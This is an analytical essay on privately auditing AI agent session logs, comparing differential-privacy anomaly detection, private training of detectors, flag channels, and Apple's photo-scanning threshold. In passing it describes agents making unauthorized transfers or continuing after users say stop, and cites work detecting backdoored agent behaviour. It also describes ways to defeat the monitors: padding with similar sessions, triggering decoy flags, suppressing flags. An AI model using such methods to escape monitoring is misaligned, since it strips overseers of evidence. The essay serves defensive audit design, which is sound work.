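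She also has no control over this. If 110 similar sessions took place in August, her August session had full protection. If 60 of those users then leave the service, she loses that protection in September even though she changed nothing.

Asif and colleagues justify protecting only some records by citing European data protection law, which they say allows people to lose privacy over illegal activity. That may justify withholding protection from fraudsters, but a record can be unusual without involving anything illegal. They are more convincing when they argue that the loss is gradual and that the great majority of records keep the full guarantee. In their credit card data, about 0.036% of records were anomalies. The same share of the September log would be about 360 sessions, of which perhaps one or two would contain something the auditor needs to know about.

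The opposite choice is to give outliers more protection than other people. The 2021 paper discusses earlier work by Lui and Pass that does this because outliers are the easiest to single out. Asif and colleagues note that this makes detection even less accurate than it is under ordinary differential privacy. If the firm knows only how many sessions resemble the unusual patient's and how many resemble the split payment, no setting can both protect the patient and expose the payment.

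The firm can reduce the harm by comparing sessions only on what the agent did, such as how often it retried a payment or how many transfers it made. A user's rare illness is then less likely to make a session stand out. Some users with unusual needs will still stand out, because they give their agents unusual tasks.

### Asking about every session

The 43.8% and 0.0015% in the worked example apply to one question about one record. Asif and colleagues call this task *anomaly identification* and leave finding all the anomalies in a dataset to future work.

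Under their composition rule, the epsilons for questions about sessions more than twice the radius apart don't add together, because no session can affect both answers. For questions about nearby sessions, the total epsilon is the epsilon per question times the largest number of questions about sessions within the radius of any one point. An auditor who asks about a few isolated sessions in different parts of the log therefore uses little of the privacy budget.

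Asking about every session makes the total epsilon much larger. If an ordinary session has 5,000 others within the radius, then 5,000 questions at epsilon 0.25 give a total of about 1,250. To keep the total at 1, epsilon would have to be 0.0002 per question, and the answer about even a completely isolated session would be wrong 49% of the time. This is a worst-case bound, and the answers would usually reveal much less. But the same bound applies to the paper's detection rates, which seem to require a question about every record. In the credit card data, a normal record has at least 1,023 records within the radius, so at epsilon 0.1 per question the total for an ordinary customer is about 100 or more.

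The auditor could ask only about sessions that already look suspicious for another reason, such as a complaint. The firm could also pick the sessions, but its choice would depend on the log and could itself reveal something about ordinary users.

### Who chooses the radius and the margin

The choice of β, r, k and the distance measure determines whose sessions are protected. A smaller radius makes more sessions anomalous and removes their protection, while a larger one can make the split payment look normal. Asif and colleagues suggest that experts choose the values or that the firm estimate them from the data, with differentially private methods if necessary. In their tests, they picked the radius that best matched known anomalies, but a firm looking for a new kind of misbehavior has no known anomalies to match.

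As with rules that exempt violators, sensitive privacy doesn't prevent an abusive choice of definition. The 2021 paper gives the extreme case, in which the anomaly definition counts no record as normal. No record is then sensitive, so a mechanism that always gives exact answers satisfies sensitive privacy. Asif and colleagues describe a class of definitions that avoids such cases, but a firm could stay within that class and still choose a very small radius. An auditor should therefore ask for both the value of epsilon and the share of sessions that keeps the full guarantee.

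A person who understands the settings could also defeat the detector. If β is 100, running 100 similar sessions from automated accounts would make a suspicious session count as normal. The same thing can happen by accident, since 500 sessions with the same faulty instruction may all count as normal when compared with each other. A neighbor count therefore can't replace a noisy count of stated violations.

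None of these four papers tests its method on agent logs. The medical and financial datasets are tables of numbers, in which distance is easy to define. An agent's session is a sequence of tool calls and free text, and two sessions can be almost the same except for the one step that breaks a rule. If the firm's measure of distance gives that step little weight, the session will have thousands of neighbors, and an accurate, private answer about it won't help the auditor find the violation.

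## Training the detector privately and running it on each record

The payments firm can score September's sessions with a noisy grid of August counts, but the grid works only with a few numeric attributes. A machine-learning model can process a whole sequence of tool calls. The firm can train one on past sessions with differential privacy, then run it on each new session without adding noise.

The limit on revealing one violation doesn't apply to the detector's flag, because the privacy guarantee now covers the training set, which doesn't contain the violating session. The detector could flag September's unauthorized transfer with near certainty and still protect every August training session with an epsilon of 1. As with the grid, judging more sessions uses no more of the privacy budget.

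In return, the session being judged has no protection. Du, Jia and Song (2019) acknowledge this about their own version of the design in *Robust Anomaly Detection and Backdoor Attack Detection via Differential Privacy*. If the firm later trains October's detector on the September sessions, the guarantee covers those sessions' influence on that detector, but not the flags already raised.

Private training matters mainly if the detector leaves the firm, such as when the auditor runs it or several firms share it. Neural networks can memorize rare training examples, so someone with a copy of the model might recover parts of the sessions it was trained on.

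### Private training, step by step

A neural network learns through many small corrections. For each training example, software computes a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to change each of the model's parameters to reduce the error on that example. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, describe the standard private version, called DP-SGD:

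1. Draw a random batch of training examples.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each example.
3. Clip each gradient, which means shrinking it to length S if it is longer than that.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation z·S to each number in the sum.
5. Divide by the batch size, update the model, and add the privacy cost of this step to the running total.

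Clipping makes S the sensitivity, just as a cap on payments sets the sensitivity of a noisy sum. The privacy accounting uses the fact that most batches don't include any given example. In one test with batches of 256 images and z at 0.8, more than 12,000 updates gave a total epsilon of 6.23, with delta at one in a million.

### Learning what is normal

One kind of detector learns to predict or reconstruct ordinary records and flags any record it predicts or reconstructs poorly. If the training data contains some anomalies, a network trained without differential privacy may memorize them and later treat similar records as normal. Du and colleagues argue that private training helps because it limits how much the model can learn from a few unusual records.

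They support this with a theorem about the model's error, measured from 0 to 1. Let T be the least by which an ideal model's error on an outlier exceeds its average error on normal data. For a private model trained on n normal records and c outliers, the expected gap is, with probability 1 − γ, at least

T − 2·(ξ + √(n(e^ε − 1 + δ)²/2 · ln(2/γ)) + e^(cε) − 1 + c·e^(cε)·δ)

Here ξ bounds how far the private model's error can be from the ideal model's. It grows as epsilon falls, while the other terms in the bracket shrink, so the best amount of noise is an intermediate one. But T can't exceed 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing unless the bracket is below one half. With 60,000 records and γ at 5%, the square root alone exceeds one half once epsilon is above about 0.0015. The theorem therefore can't explain results at practical epsilons, and the evidence for private training comes from the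 experiments.

In the first experiment, Du and colleagues mixed images of letters into a training set of 60,000 images, mostly digits. They trained a network to compress and reconstruct the images, then looked for the letters. A score of 100 means that every letter had a higher error than every digit:

| Share of letters | Ordinary training | Clipping only | Best result with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
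| 0.1% | 99.9 | 99.9 | 100 |
| 0.5% | 92.1 | 98.3 | 98.5 |
| 5% | 84.3 | 83.9 | 96.8 |
| 10% | 72.2 | 77.8 | 97.1 |

Private training improves detection substantially when anomalies are common. At an anomaly rate of 0.5%, clipping alone produces nearly all of the improvement, although clipping without noise gives no privacy guarantee. At 0.1%, there is almost no room for improvement, and the strongest noise that still let the model train properly lowered the score to 90. Violations in the September log are a thousand times rarer than that, so the firm shouldn't expect private training to improve detection there, though moderate noise may do little harm.

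The second experiment used records that are closer to agent logs. They came from a file system running on 203 machines and were grouped into about 575,000 sessions, which experts had labeled normal or abnormal. An existing detector called DeepLog turns each log message into a code for its type and learns to predict the next code. It flags a session if a message is not among its top predictions. Du and colleagues trained it privately on 4,855 normal sessions and tested it on 553,366 normal and 16,838 abnormal ones. In its published results, DeepLog missed 619 anomalies and raised 833 false alarms. With z at 1, the private version missed 383 and raised 762 false alarms. With z at 0.25, it missed 123 but raised 1,040.

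These are good results, but forgetting outliers can't explain them, because the training set contained only normal sessions. The noise may have kept the model from fitting a small training set too closely. Du and colleagues also highlight the best of many settings, apparently chosen using results on the test sessions, and report the noise level but not epsilon. In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's digit tests, z had to be at least 0.7 to keep epsilon below 10, so a z of 0.25 probably gives very weak protection.

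Private training can also make it harder for someone to corrupt the detector by planting training records. Du and colleagues altered a few pixels in 1% of their training images and gave those images wrong labels. The alteration then caused an ordinary model to mislabel 97% of altered test images, but a privately trained model mislabeled fewer than 0.5%. Clipping gradients without adding noise was just as effective as full private training.

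### Adding noise to the records instead

Ezzeddine, Saad and colleagues (2024), in *Differential Privacy for Anomaly Detection*, found that privacy can greatly reduce accuracy. But they added noise to the training records themselves, not to the model's updates. They tested two standard detectors: isolation forest, which looks for records that are easy to separate from the rest, and local outlier factor, which compares how crowded a record's surroundings are with those of its neighbors. The table shows their scores with Laplace noise, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect:

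| Detector and dataset | No noise | Epsilon 5 | Epsilon 1 | Epsilon 0.1 | Epsilon 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest, mammography | 74 | 73 | 72 | 66 | 53 |
| Isolation forest, thyroid disease | 89 | 54 | 56 | 51 | 50 |
| Isolation forest, bank customers | 64 | 58 | 57 | 52 | 52 |
| Local outlier factor, mammography | 74 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 66 |
| Local outlier factor, thyroid disease | 56 | 56 | 56 | 53 | 51 |
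| Local outlier factor, bank customers | 59 | 59 | 59 | 59 | 59 |

On the thyroid data, even an epsilon of 5 made a good detector almost useless. Ezzeddine and colleagues consider local outlier factor more robust, but on two of the three datasets it was only slightly better than guessing before differential privacy was applied.

These results don't contradict those of Du and colleagues. DP-SGD adds noise to sums over whole batches, and that noise partly averages out over thousands of updates, whereas noise added to each record blurs the differences that make an anomaly stand out. A firm that already holds the raw log can avoid this blurring by adding the noise during training instead.

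### Learning from labeled violations

A detector that learns to recognize violations from confirmed cases faces the opposite problem, because the cases it most needs are rare. The earlier limit on detection now applies to the training examples. Suppose a private detector trained without any examples of a certain violation has a 1 in 10,000 chance of flagging a session that contains it. Each example can multiply that chance by at most e^ε. At epsilon 1, ignoring delta, the chance is at most 0.027% after one example, 1.5% after five and 81% after nine. No private training method can reliably learn this violation from fewer than nine examples, and real methods need many more.

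Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov measured the loss by cutting the images of the digit 8 to 500, compared with about 6,000 for each other digit. An ordinary model still recognized 97% of the 8s. Clipping alone or noise alone reduced this to 93%, and the two together reduced it to 77%, while accuracy on the common digits fell only from 99% to 98%. Rare examples produce large gradients because the model handles them badly. Clipping therefore removes most of what the model could learn from them, and the noise hides much of the rest. With only 50 images of the digit, the model couldn't learn it at any epsilon below 10.

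*Neither Private Nor Fair* (2020) adds that this gap can widen during training, because more of the rare examples become outliers as the model gets better at the common ones. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reports that accuracy fell by 68 percentage points for a rare digit and 7 for the others, but finds no consistent extra loss for minorities in two datasets about people. *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023) compares private and ordinary models at the same overall accuracy and finds that they do about equally well on their worst class. Private training may therefore harm rare classes partly by making the whole model less accurate, but an auditor still has to use that less accurate model.

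The usual remedies for rare classes work poorly with differential privacy. *Differential Privacy Under Class Imbalance* (Rosenblatt, Lut and colleagues, 2024) shows that copying the rare examples multiplies epsilon. If the firm had 12 confirmed violations among a million training sessions, it would need about 83,000 copies of each to balance the classes, which would multiply epsilon by about 83,000. SMOTE, a popular method, creates new examples by blending similar ones. In the paper's calculation for data with 25 attributes, doubling the rare class this way raises epsilon from 1 to 213. Giving rare examples more weight doesn't raise epsilon, but clipping still limits each weighted gradient to length S.

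On eight datasets, a private neural network with such weights ranked last on seven of eight measures. The best approach privately generated artificial data with as many rare records as common ones, then trained an ordinary model on it. That approach works only for data with few attributes. In the simplest case that Rosenblatt and colleagues analyze, the error caused by privacy depends on epsilon times the number of rare examples, so adding millions of innocent sessions would not reduce it.

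### Fraud and intrusion studies from 2026

Private fraud detection can work well largely because there are many examples of fraud to learn from. In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE*, Roth, Tickoo and colleagues (2026) simulated five banks that train a shared model without exchanging their records. Together the banks had a million transactions, as many as the payments firm has sessions, but about 5,500 were fraudulent. The F1 score combines the share of frauds caught with the share of flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. The model scored 0.920 without differential privacy, 0.879 at epsilon 10 and 0.791 at epsilon 1. The data were artificial and fixed rules generated the frauds, so real fraud would probably be harder to detect.

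*Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection* (Tory, Ali and colleagues, 2026) used network traffic with much rarer attacks, divided among ten simulated participants. F1 fell from 0.954 without differential privacy to 0.738 at epsilon 1, where the detector caught 52.5% of the 80 attacks of one rare type and one of the five computer worms. At epsilon 3, it caught at least four of the worms. Five worms are too few to give a reliable detection rate. The server also combined the participants' updates by taking medians, which can suppress rare signals even without differential privacy.

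F1 at epsilon 1 was only 0.007 before Tory and colleagues adjusted the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Poor tuning can therefore cause some of the performance loss that seems to come from privacy. However, every trial run on private data uses some of the privacy budget, so Rosenblatt and colleagues left their private models untuned. Many researchers don't count the budget used by these runs.

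### What this means for agents

Learning what is normal is the more promising use of private training for agent logs, because ordinary sessions are plentiful. *TraceAegis* (2025) presents an anomaly detector for agents that needs only the inputs, outputs and order of tool calls, though it doesn't use differential privacy. A similar detector could easily flag 40 payments in two minutes. But if it received only the tool names, it would miss a typical unauthorized transfer, because an agent can use the same tools in the same order whether or not the user agreed to the amount.

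A detector that learns from violations needs confirmed cases, and few exist. *TrajAD* (2026) notes the lack of datasets that contrast normal and anomalous agent sessions, and creates artificial anomalies by altering correct sessions. If the firm wrote the original sessions itself, these examples would contain no private data and need no noise. If it altered real sessions, the training set could include several versions of each, which would raise epsilon just as copying does. Artificial examples can also mislead a detector. According to *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026), an earlier detector built on 35,000 artificial traces wrongly flagged 66.7% of harmless traces.

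Firms could also pool their confirmed cases. In Roth and colleagues' study, banks that trained only on their own data, without differential privacy, averaged an F1 of 0.643, while the shared model reached 0.791 at epsilon 1. The shared model trained for longer, but the gap is still the best argument for private training across firms that run similar agents.

A new model release can make a detector obsolete. *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (2025) tested detectors of hidden malicious behavior on agents built on six language models. Detectors trained on one model's traces were 92.7% accurate on that model and 49.2% accurate on the others, where guessing would give 50%. A detector that took account of which model produced each trace was 90.6% accurate. The payments firm might therefore need to retrain after every release, when it has few sessions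 from the new model. Reusing old sessions for training would also use more of their privacy budget each time.

### Explaining a flag

A customer firm blamed for a flagged session will want a reason it can check. Ezzeddine and colleagues examined SHAP, a method that divides a detector's score among the attributes that contributed to it. With isolation forest, noise changed these explanations more as epsilon fell, and at an epsilon of 0.01 they could be almost unrelated to the originals. With local outlier factor, the relative importance of the attributes changed much less. Roth and colleagues found that SHAP pointed to sensible attributes, such as location for location-based fraud, but they appear to have checked only the model without differential privacy. How DP-SGD affects explanations of agent sessions is untested.

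Explanations can also leak private data. *Balancing Explainability Strength And Privacy* (2026) warns that the most faithful explanations may reveal the most, especially if outsiders can request many of them. It proposes differentially private counterfactuals, which describe a change to the record that would have changed the verdict, and tests them on insider-threat detection. If the firm trains its detector privately and computes the explanation only from the detector and the flagged session, the post-processing rule already protects the training sessions. An explanation that compares the flagged session with real past sessions would lose this protection.

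Even a stable explanation shows only why the score was high. "New payee, unusual hour" could equally describe September's unauthorized transfer or a user paying an emergency plumber. To defend itself, the customer firm needs to see the payment call and anything in the record about the user's consent.

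## Combining noisy statistics with individual flags

Noisy totals can't show whether a user authorized a disputed transfer. One compromise is to use noisy statistics for questions about all sessions and flags for individual sessions. A flag is a notice that one identified session needs review, and it goes to someone who is allowed to open the records behind it.

### How the two channels work

The payments firm could set up the design as follows:

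1. A program checks every session against a published list of rules, and perhaps with a trained detector. It runs where the firm keeps the raw log, so no records leave at this stage.
2. The firm computes totals over all sessions, adds noise, and sends them to the auditor.
3. For each session that fails a check, the program creates a flag with the session number, the rule and the step where the problem occurred.
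4. The flag goes to a reviewer, who may open the record only under conditions agreed beforehand.
5. The reviewer confirms or clears the flag and tells the auditor the result.

The reviewer could work for the payments firm, the customer firm, the auditor or an independent body. The choice matters because either firm may be at fault.

The compliance monitor built by Kahani and colleagues already produces flags of this kind. It also keeps blocked actions in a separate audit record, so stopping a violation doesn't erase the evidence. The researchers wrote the same rules in a form that an outsider can run on a stored log with standard software, and the versions gave the same results at every step of every test log. An auditor could use such a version to check whether the firm applied its published rules.

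### What the guarantee covers

The totals have an epsilon. The flags have none, because an accurate list of flagged sessions can't be differentially private.

Suppose each flag depends only on the session's own record. Two logs that differ in one unflagged session then produce identical flags, and the probability of any given set of noisy totals differs between them by a factor of at most e^ε. Releasing the flags and the totals together therefore gives every unflagged session the same epsilon as releasing the totals alone. Flagged sessions, including innocent ones, are protected only by the conditions for opening them. If flags depend on comparisons between sessions, unflagged sessions lose this guarantee too.

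The firm could give the flag channel an epsilon by randomly withholding some flags, as one-sided privacy requires, but the auditor would then miss some violations.

Exact flags can also undo the noise on the totals. Suppose the firm publishes a noisy count of 2.4 unauthorized transfers, and the auditor receives one flag for that rule. The auditor then knows that the true count is one and the noise was 1.4. Noise also fails to hide any other count that the auditor can work out from the flags, such as violations per customer firm. If the firm mistakenly reused the same draw of noise for its count of clinic payments, the auditor could subtract 1.4 from that count to get the exact number.

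Counts that include unflagged sessions stay protected if each count has its own noise. The auditor may know that the flagged session is one of the 412,306 with a payment, but is as uncertain as before about the other sessions.

The firm could give the auditor the exact number of flags and use no privacy budget on it. Or it could send the flags to a separate reviewer and only the noisy totals to the auditor. The epsilon for flagged sessions then holds only against people who never see a flag, and one careless reviewer can break that guarantee by disclosing a flag.

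### False alarms

At a base rate of one in a million, nearly all flags can be wrong even when the checks are very accurate. The table assumes that the checks always catch September's unauthorized transfer.

| False alarm rate | Innocent sessions flagged | Chance that a given flag is the violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 1% |
| 0.001% | about 10 | 9% |
| 0.0001% | about 1 | about 50% |

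At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the firm exposes about 1,000 innocent sessions to find one violation. A user with 12 sessions a month has a 13% chance that a reviewer will open at least one of them within a year. At a rate of 0.001%, the firm exposes about ten innocent sessions per violation, and the user's chance falls to 0.14%. If each review takes ten minutes, reviewing 1,000 false alarms takes about 167 hours, while reviewing ten takes less than two.

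It also takes a lot of data to show that a false alarm rate is as low as 0.001%. If the checks flag none of 300,000 innocent test sessions, the firm can be 95% confident only that the rate is below 0.001%. In the stress test by Kahani and colleagues, the rate was as high as 16%. The everyday rate should be lower, but it would have to be 16,000 times lower to reach 0.001%.

A second check can reduce false alarms. If the first check wrongly flags 0.1% of sessions and the second wrongly confirms 1% of those, about ten false alarms remain per million sessions. This assumes that the two checks make independent mistakes. If a user approved a transfer by phone, both checks will find no consent in the record and wrongly flag the transfer.

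### Random inspection

The auditor could instead open 1% of sessions at random, which would expose 10,000 sessions and give a 1% chance of catching the single transfer. A flag channel with a 0.1% false alarm rate would expose about 1,000 sessions and would always catch the transfer if the check works.

Inspecting a random 1% of sessions technically satisfies differential privacy, with epsilon at zero and delta at 1%, but a delta that large allows the auditor to read 10,000 complete sessions out of a million.

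Random sampling has the advantage of needing no rule. If 300 sessions contain an unanticipated problem, a 1% sample has about a 95% chance of including at least one. If the auditor reads 10,000 random unflagged sessions and finds nothing wrong, the checks have probably missed fewer than about 300 violations. That result would be useful for common failures, but it provides almost no evidence about a single transfer.

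### Conditions for opening a record

A reviewer can clear many flags without reading the whole session. With staged disclosure, the reviewer first sees only the rule and the step, then the payment call and any record of consent, and finally the full session if the flag is still unresolved. If the second stage clears 95% of 1,000 false alarms, the reviewer opens 50 complete sessions instead of 1,000.

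The firm can also require approval by two parties. A mirrored copy of Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service* describes a version of this in which reviewers can read only material that the monitoring system has flagged, and must request it by its identifier and get a team manager's approval. This guards against a curious employee, but the reviewer and the manager both work for Microsoft. The payments firm could go further by encrypting its records with a key split between itself and the auditor, so that neither could open a record alone.

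*Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), a paper on the risks of scanning people's devices, compares such controls with bank rules that require several officers to authorize large transactions. It notes that these rules have failed because trusted insiders broke them, as when the trader Nick Leeson destroyed Barings Bank. A split key also gives the payments firm a veto over evidence of its own mistakes, so the agreement would need a way around it, such as a regulator who can approve access when the firm refuses.

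An inspection budget caps how many records the reviewer may open. It limits the exposure no matter how badly the checks perform, but it can also cause the reviewer to miss the violation. With 1,001 flags in random order and a budget of 200 records, the reviewer reaches the real violation about 20% of the time. Someone who wanted to hide a violation could lower that chance further by running harmless sessions that set off the rules.

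The last condition is an opening threshold on the number of matches per account. Apple published an unusually detailed design for one.

### Apple's photo-scanning design

In August 2021, Apple announced a system to find known images of child sexual abuse among the photos that people upload to iCloud. Apple (2021) describes how it would work:

1. The phone computes a perceptual hash of each photo, a short code that stays the same if someone resizes or crops the image. It compares the code with an encrypted database of codes for known abuse images. The encryption prevents the phone from learning whether the photo matches.
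2. The phone uploads the photo with an encrypted "safety voucher", which contains a low-resolution copy.
3. Apple's server can decrypt the matching vouchers only after the account passes a threshold, initially 30 matches. It can't decrypt the others at all.
4. The server checks the matching copies with a second, independent hash, in case somebody has altered harmless images to fool the first one.
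5. A person looks at the copies. If they show abuse, Apple disables the account and reports it to a child safety organization.

The threshold relies on secret sharing, as Decentralized Thoughts' *The private set intersection (PSI) protocol of the Apple CSAM detection system* (2021) explains. Each match gives the server one share of a key. In the standard method, the key is the value of a polynomial at zero, and each share is another point on its graph. For a threshold of 30, the polynomial has degree 29, so 30 points determine it. With only 29 points, every key remains possible, so no amount of computing power can find the right one.

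Secret sharing alone would let the server count an account's matches below the threshold, so the phone also uploads dummy matches, which contain only noise. Pinkas writes in *Technical Assessment of CSAM Detection* that the server at first learns only the combined number of real and dummy matches. Once the real matches pass the threshold, the server can tell the real matches from the dummies.

The dummy matches act like the noise in a count, but Apple's review gives no epsilon for them. It says phones create them "with a certain probability" and in proportion to the threshold. Open Privacy's *A Closer Look at Fuzzy Threshold PSI (ftPSI-AD)* criticizes the protocol because its promise of "some uncertainty" about the number of matches is never quantified. The criticism is fair because the protection depends on how widely the number of dummies varies. If every phone created exactly 20, the server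 could subtract 20 and get the number of real matches.

### Where the number 30 came from

Apple compared 100 million harmless photos with the database and got three false matches, and it got none from about 500,000 pornographic images of adults. It then assumed a higher error rate of one in a million, and chose the threshold so that the chance of wrongly flagging any given account would be below one in a trillion. Apple calls the assumed rate a safety margin of two orders of magnitude, but it is only about 33 times the measured rate.

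If errors are independent, a threshold of 30 matches meets the one-in-a-trillion target for a library of up to about 5.8 million photos, and five matches would be enough for a library of 10,000. But errors may not be independent, because 30 nearly identical photos could all match by mistake for the same reason. The second hash and the human reviewer are there to catch such cases.

The threshold protects innocent people very well, but Apple cannot tell an account with one real match from an account with none. Apple accepted this because it wanted to find collections of images.

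The payments firm would face the same trade-off. Suppose every user has 12 sessions a month, the false alarm rate is 0.1%, errors are independent and the checks always catch a real violation:

| Flags needed to open an account | Innocent accounts opened per month | Chance of opening the account with the single transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 990 | 100% |
| 2 | about 5 | 1.1% |
| 3 | about 0.02 | 0.005% |

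Requiring a second flag eliminates more than 99% of the wrongly opened accounts, but also nearly 99% of the chance of finding September's violation, because the account then opens only if one of the user's other 11 sessions sets off a false alarm. If a faulty instruction had caused five unauthorized transfers in the same account, a threshold of three flags would have caught them while opening almost no innocent users' accounts.

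The threshold also has to fit the size of the account. If the firm counts flags per customer, a customer with 40,000 sessions gets about 40 false alarms a month. With a threshold of 30, that customer's records would be opened in about 19 months out of 20, even if its agents did nothing wrong.

### Why Apple dropped the design

*Bugs in our Pockets* argues that child protection is too complex for a rule of "thirty strikes and you're out." Alarms differ in seriousness, and unless people screen them, a threshold high enough to keep their number manageable will miss most of the serious ones. It also warns that governments could order a company to search for other material, and that insiders or hackers could misuse the system. Searching on people's phones makes these risks worse because it reaches files that might never have left the device.

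Apple had prepared answers to some of these concerns. The database would contain only codes submitted by at least two organizations in different jurisdictions, every user would get the same software, and outside auditors could check the database. Apple also promised to refuse any request to search for other material.

These answers did not end the protests. Apple paused the plan after a month and abandoned it in December 2022. Pitz's *Apple begründet Aus für automatischen Foto-Scan* reprints the August 2023 letter in which Apple explained why. Apple wrote that it could not practically build the system without endangering its users' security and privacy. It said that scanning would give data thieves new targets, and that a tool for one kind of content could lead to demands to search for other kinds. Apple also asked how users could be sure that nobody had reconfigured the tool to look for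 political activity, a question it had answered two years earlier by pointing to its promise and its audits.

The letter also mentions innocent people on other platforms who got into trouble over ordinary photos of their babies. Their cases are a better argument against systems that classify new images than against Apple's design, which looked for copies of known ones. None of Apple's reasons concerns the arithmetic of the threshold.

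Only part of this criticism applies to agent logs. The payments firm already holds its raw log, so checking it doesn't involve searching anyone's phone. Where an agent runs on the user's device, the check can run there too. The tool by Zheng and colleagues does this, but it warns the user and doesn't report to anyone else. The payments firm still faces the same danger Apple did, that the search will widen.

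### How AI providers handle flagged material

AI companies already run flag channels on a large scale. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026. *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) lists 690,000 bans and 35,000 appeals for the first half of 2025. The increase in bans may reflect more users, better detection or more automated accounts, and the totals don't show how many bans were mistakes.

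The company usually keeps flagged material longer. On consumer plans, Anthropic keeps flagged chats for up to two years and its safety classifiers' scores for up to seven. The same periods apply to its commercial products, where it otherwise removes deleted conversations from its systems within 30 days. A false alarm can therefore reduce an innocent user's privacy long after the event.

Business customers with sensitive data often had zero data retention, under which the provider discards prompts and answers after processing them. In June 2026, Anthropic ended this for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as sending hundreds of slight variations of a prompt until one works. Anthropic now keeps these models' prompts and answers for 30 days. Its staff can't read them by default,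 but a small group of approved reviewers can open flagged ones, and each access is recorded in a log that they can't alter.

Many regulated firms could not accept this. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) presented an alternative in August. Automated checks look for patterns across related interactions, while the records stay in storage the customer controls or are encrypted with keys only the customer holds. The customer gets the full alert, and OpenAI sees only its category and severity unless the customer shares more. The one exception is images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for manual review because the law requires it to report them.

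Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published in September, announced a similar system. Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* reported more details in November, as the company began an early release. Customers still have to keep 30 days of records, but can keep them in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's software occasionally scans the stored records for 15 minutes. If it finds a possible problem, the customer gets an alert with details, and Anthropic gets an alert without access to the data.

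| Arrangement | Where the records are | Who can open a flagged one |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 30-day retention | With Anthropic or its cloud partners | A small group of approved reviewers |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's cloud account | The customer's staff |
| OpenAI, Private Safety Processing | In the customer's storage, or with OpenAI under the customer's keys | The customer's staff |
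| Microsoft, Azure OpenAI | With Microsoft | Authorized Microsoft employees |

Microsoft also lets some customers with very sensitive data opt out of storage and human review. It emails the others once it has confirmed a certain amount of abuse, and usually gives them a chance to explain or fix the problem before it suspends their access.

These arrangements protect people through encryption and access rules. The newer ones resemble the flag channel of the two-channel design, but they send the evidence to the customer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that the customer now has to staff the alert queue. If the customer's own instructions caused a violation, the reviewer works for the party at fault. An outside auditor would need a separate agreement to see any of the evidence.

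The systems also look mainly for serious misuse, such as cyberattacks, work on biological weapons and stolen credentials. OpenAI mentions agents that keep acting after a user tells them to stop, but one mistaken payment to a plumber would probably raise no alert. A limited monitoring window can also hide repeated violations. If the records go back only 30 days, two violations 31 days apart never appear together, so a threshold of two or more will not catch them. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic's September announcement did not say how long its monitoring window would be.

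In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali lists problems that encryption leaves unsolved, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Appeals are difficult because a provider that can't see the evidence can't easily judge whether its alert was right. The customer then has to give up some privacy to show that the alert was wrong.

### Rules that widen over time

A flag channel built to detect unauthorized transfers can later be used to search for other things, and each new rule is easy to add once the system exists. A government might require the payments firm to flag donations to certain groups. A software update could make this change without anyone outside noticing.

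The firm can make it harder to change the rules secretly. It could publish the rules along with a cryptographic fingerprint of the file that contains them, and let the auditor check that the program runs that file. It could also require two independent bodies to approve each new rule, as Apple planned for its database. These measures expose a change, but they can't stop a government with the legal power to order one. Apple dropped its plan, which suggests that even a company with detailed safeguards may doubt that they will work.

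The firm has a stronger reply than Apple did because it already keeps the raw log, so a government that can order new flags can probably demand the records too. The flag channel still makes a broad search easier, so the firm should keep the list of rules short and give each rule an expiry date.

### Flags that never arrive

The log holder may fail to flag its own violations. Noisy totals can reveal this if whoever suppresses the flags doesn't control the totals. Suppose the checking program automatically publishes a noisy count of flagged sessions, while a manager decides which flags to forward. The auditor subtracts the number of flags received from the noisy count, and if no flags are missing, the difference is only noise.

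The arithmetic for detecting missing flags is the same as for an alarm on a noisy count. At epsilon 1, the alarm is reliable only if at least eight flags are missing, however many arrived. If the manager withheld the flag for September's only violation, the auditor would almost certainly not notice.

Waiting helps only a little. If the manager hides one violation every month, 12 are missing after a year, but adding up the monthly differences reveals this only about half the time, because the sum also contains 12 draws of noise.

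The noise serves little purpose here. The auditor is supposed to receive every flag anyway, so an exact count would reveal nothing new about unflagged sessions and would expose even a single missing flag. The program could also number its flags in order and store the numbers where nobody can change them. If flag 1,001 follows flag 999, the auditor can ask for flag 1,000.

Neither method works if the firm controls the whole system and falsifies everything, so the auditor then needs outside evidence. Suppose a bank reports that transfers came from 412,306 different sessions, and the firm publishes a noisy count of 412,297.9. At epsilon 1, noise alone would produce a shortfall at least that large only about 0.015% of the time, so sessions are probably missing from the log. If only one session were missing, the published count would look normal.

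The auditor could also run test sessions that contain deliberate violations and see whether the flags arrive. If the firm suppressed half of all flags at random, the chance that all the flags from 20 tests would arrive is about one in a million. If it suppressed 10%, that chance would be 12%, and the auditor would need 29 tests to have a 95% chance of detecting the suppression. The tests must look like ordinary sessions, or the firm could forward their flags and hide the real ones. Tests also can't reveal a firm that forwards flags honestly all year but hides the one for an especially embarrassing transfer.

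### Violations no rule foresaw

Checks and noisy totals both miss problems that nobody thought to look for. Random inspection finds unforeseen problems that affect hundreds of sessions, and cluster summaries like Clio's can reveal common new patterns. Anomaly flags may catch a rarer case, such as the 40 split payments, but they weaken privacy protection for innocent people whose behavior is unusual.

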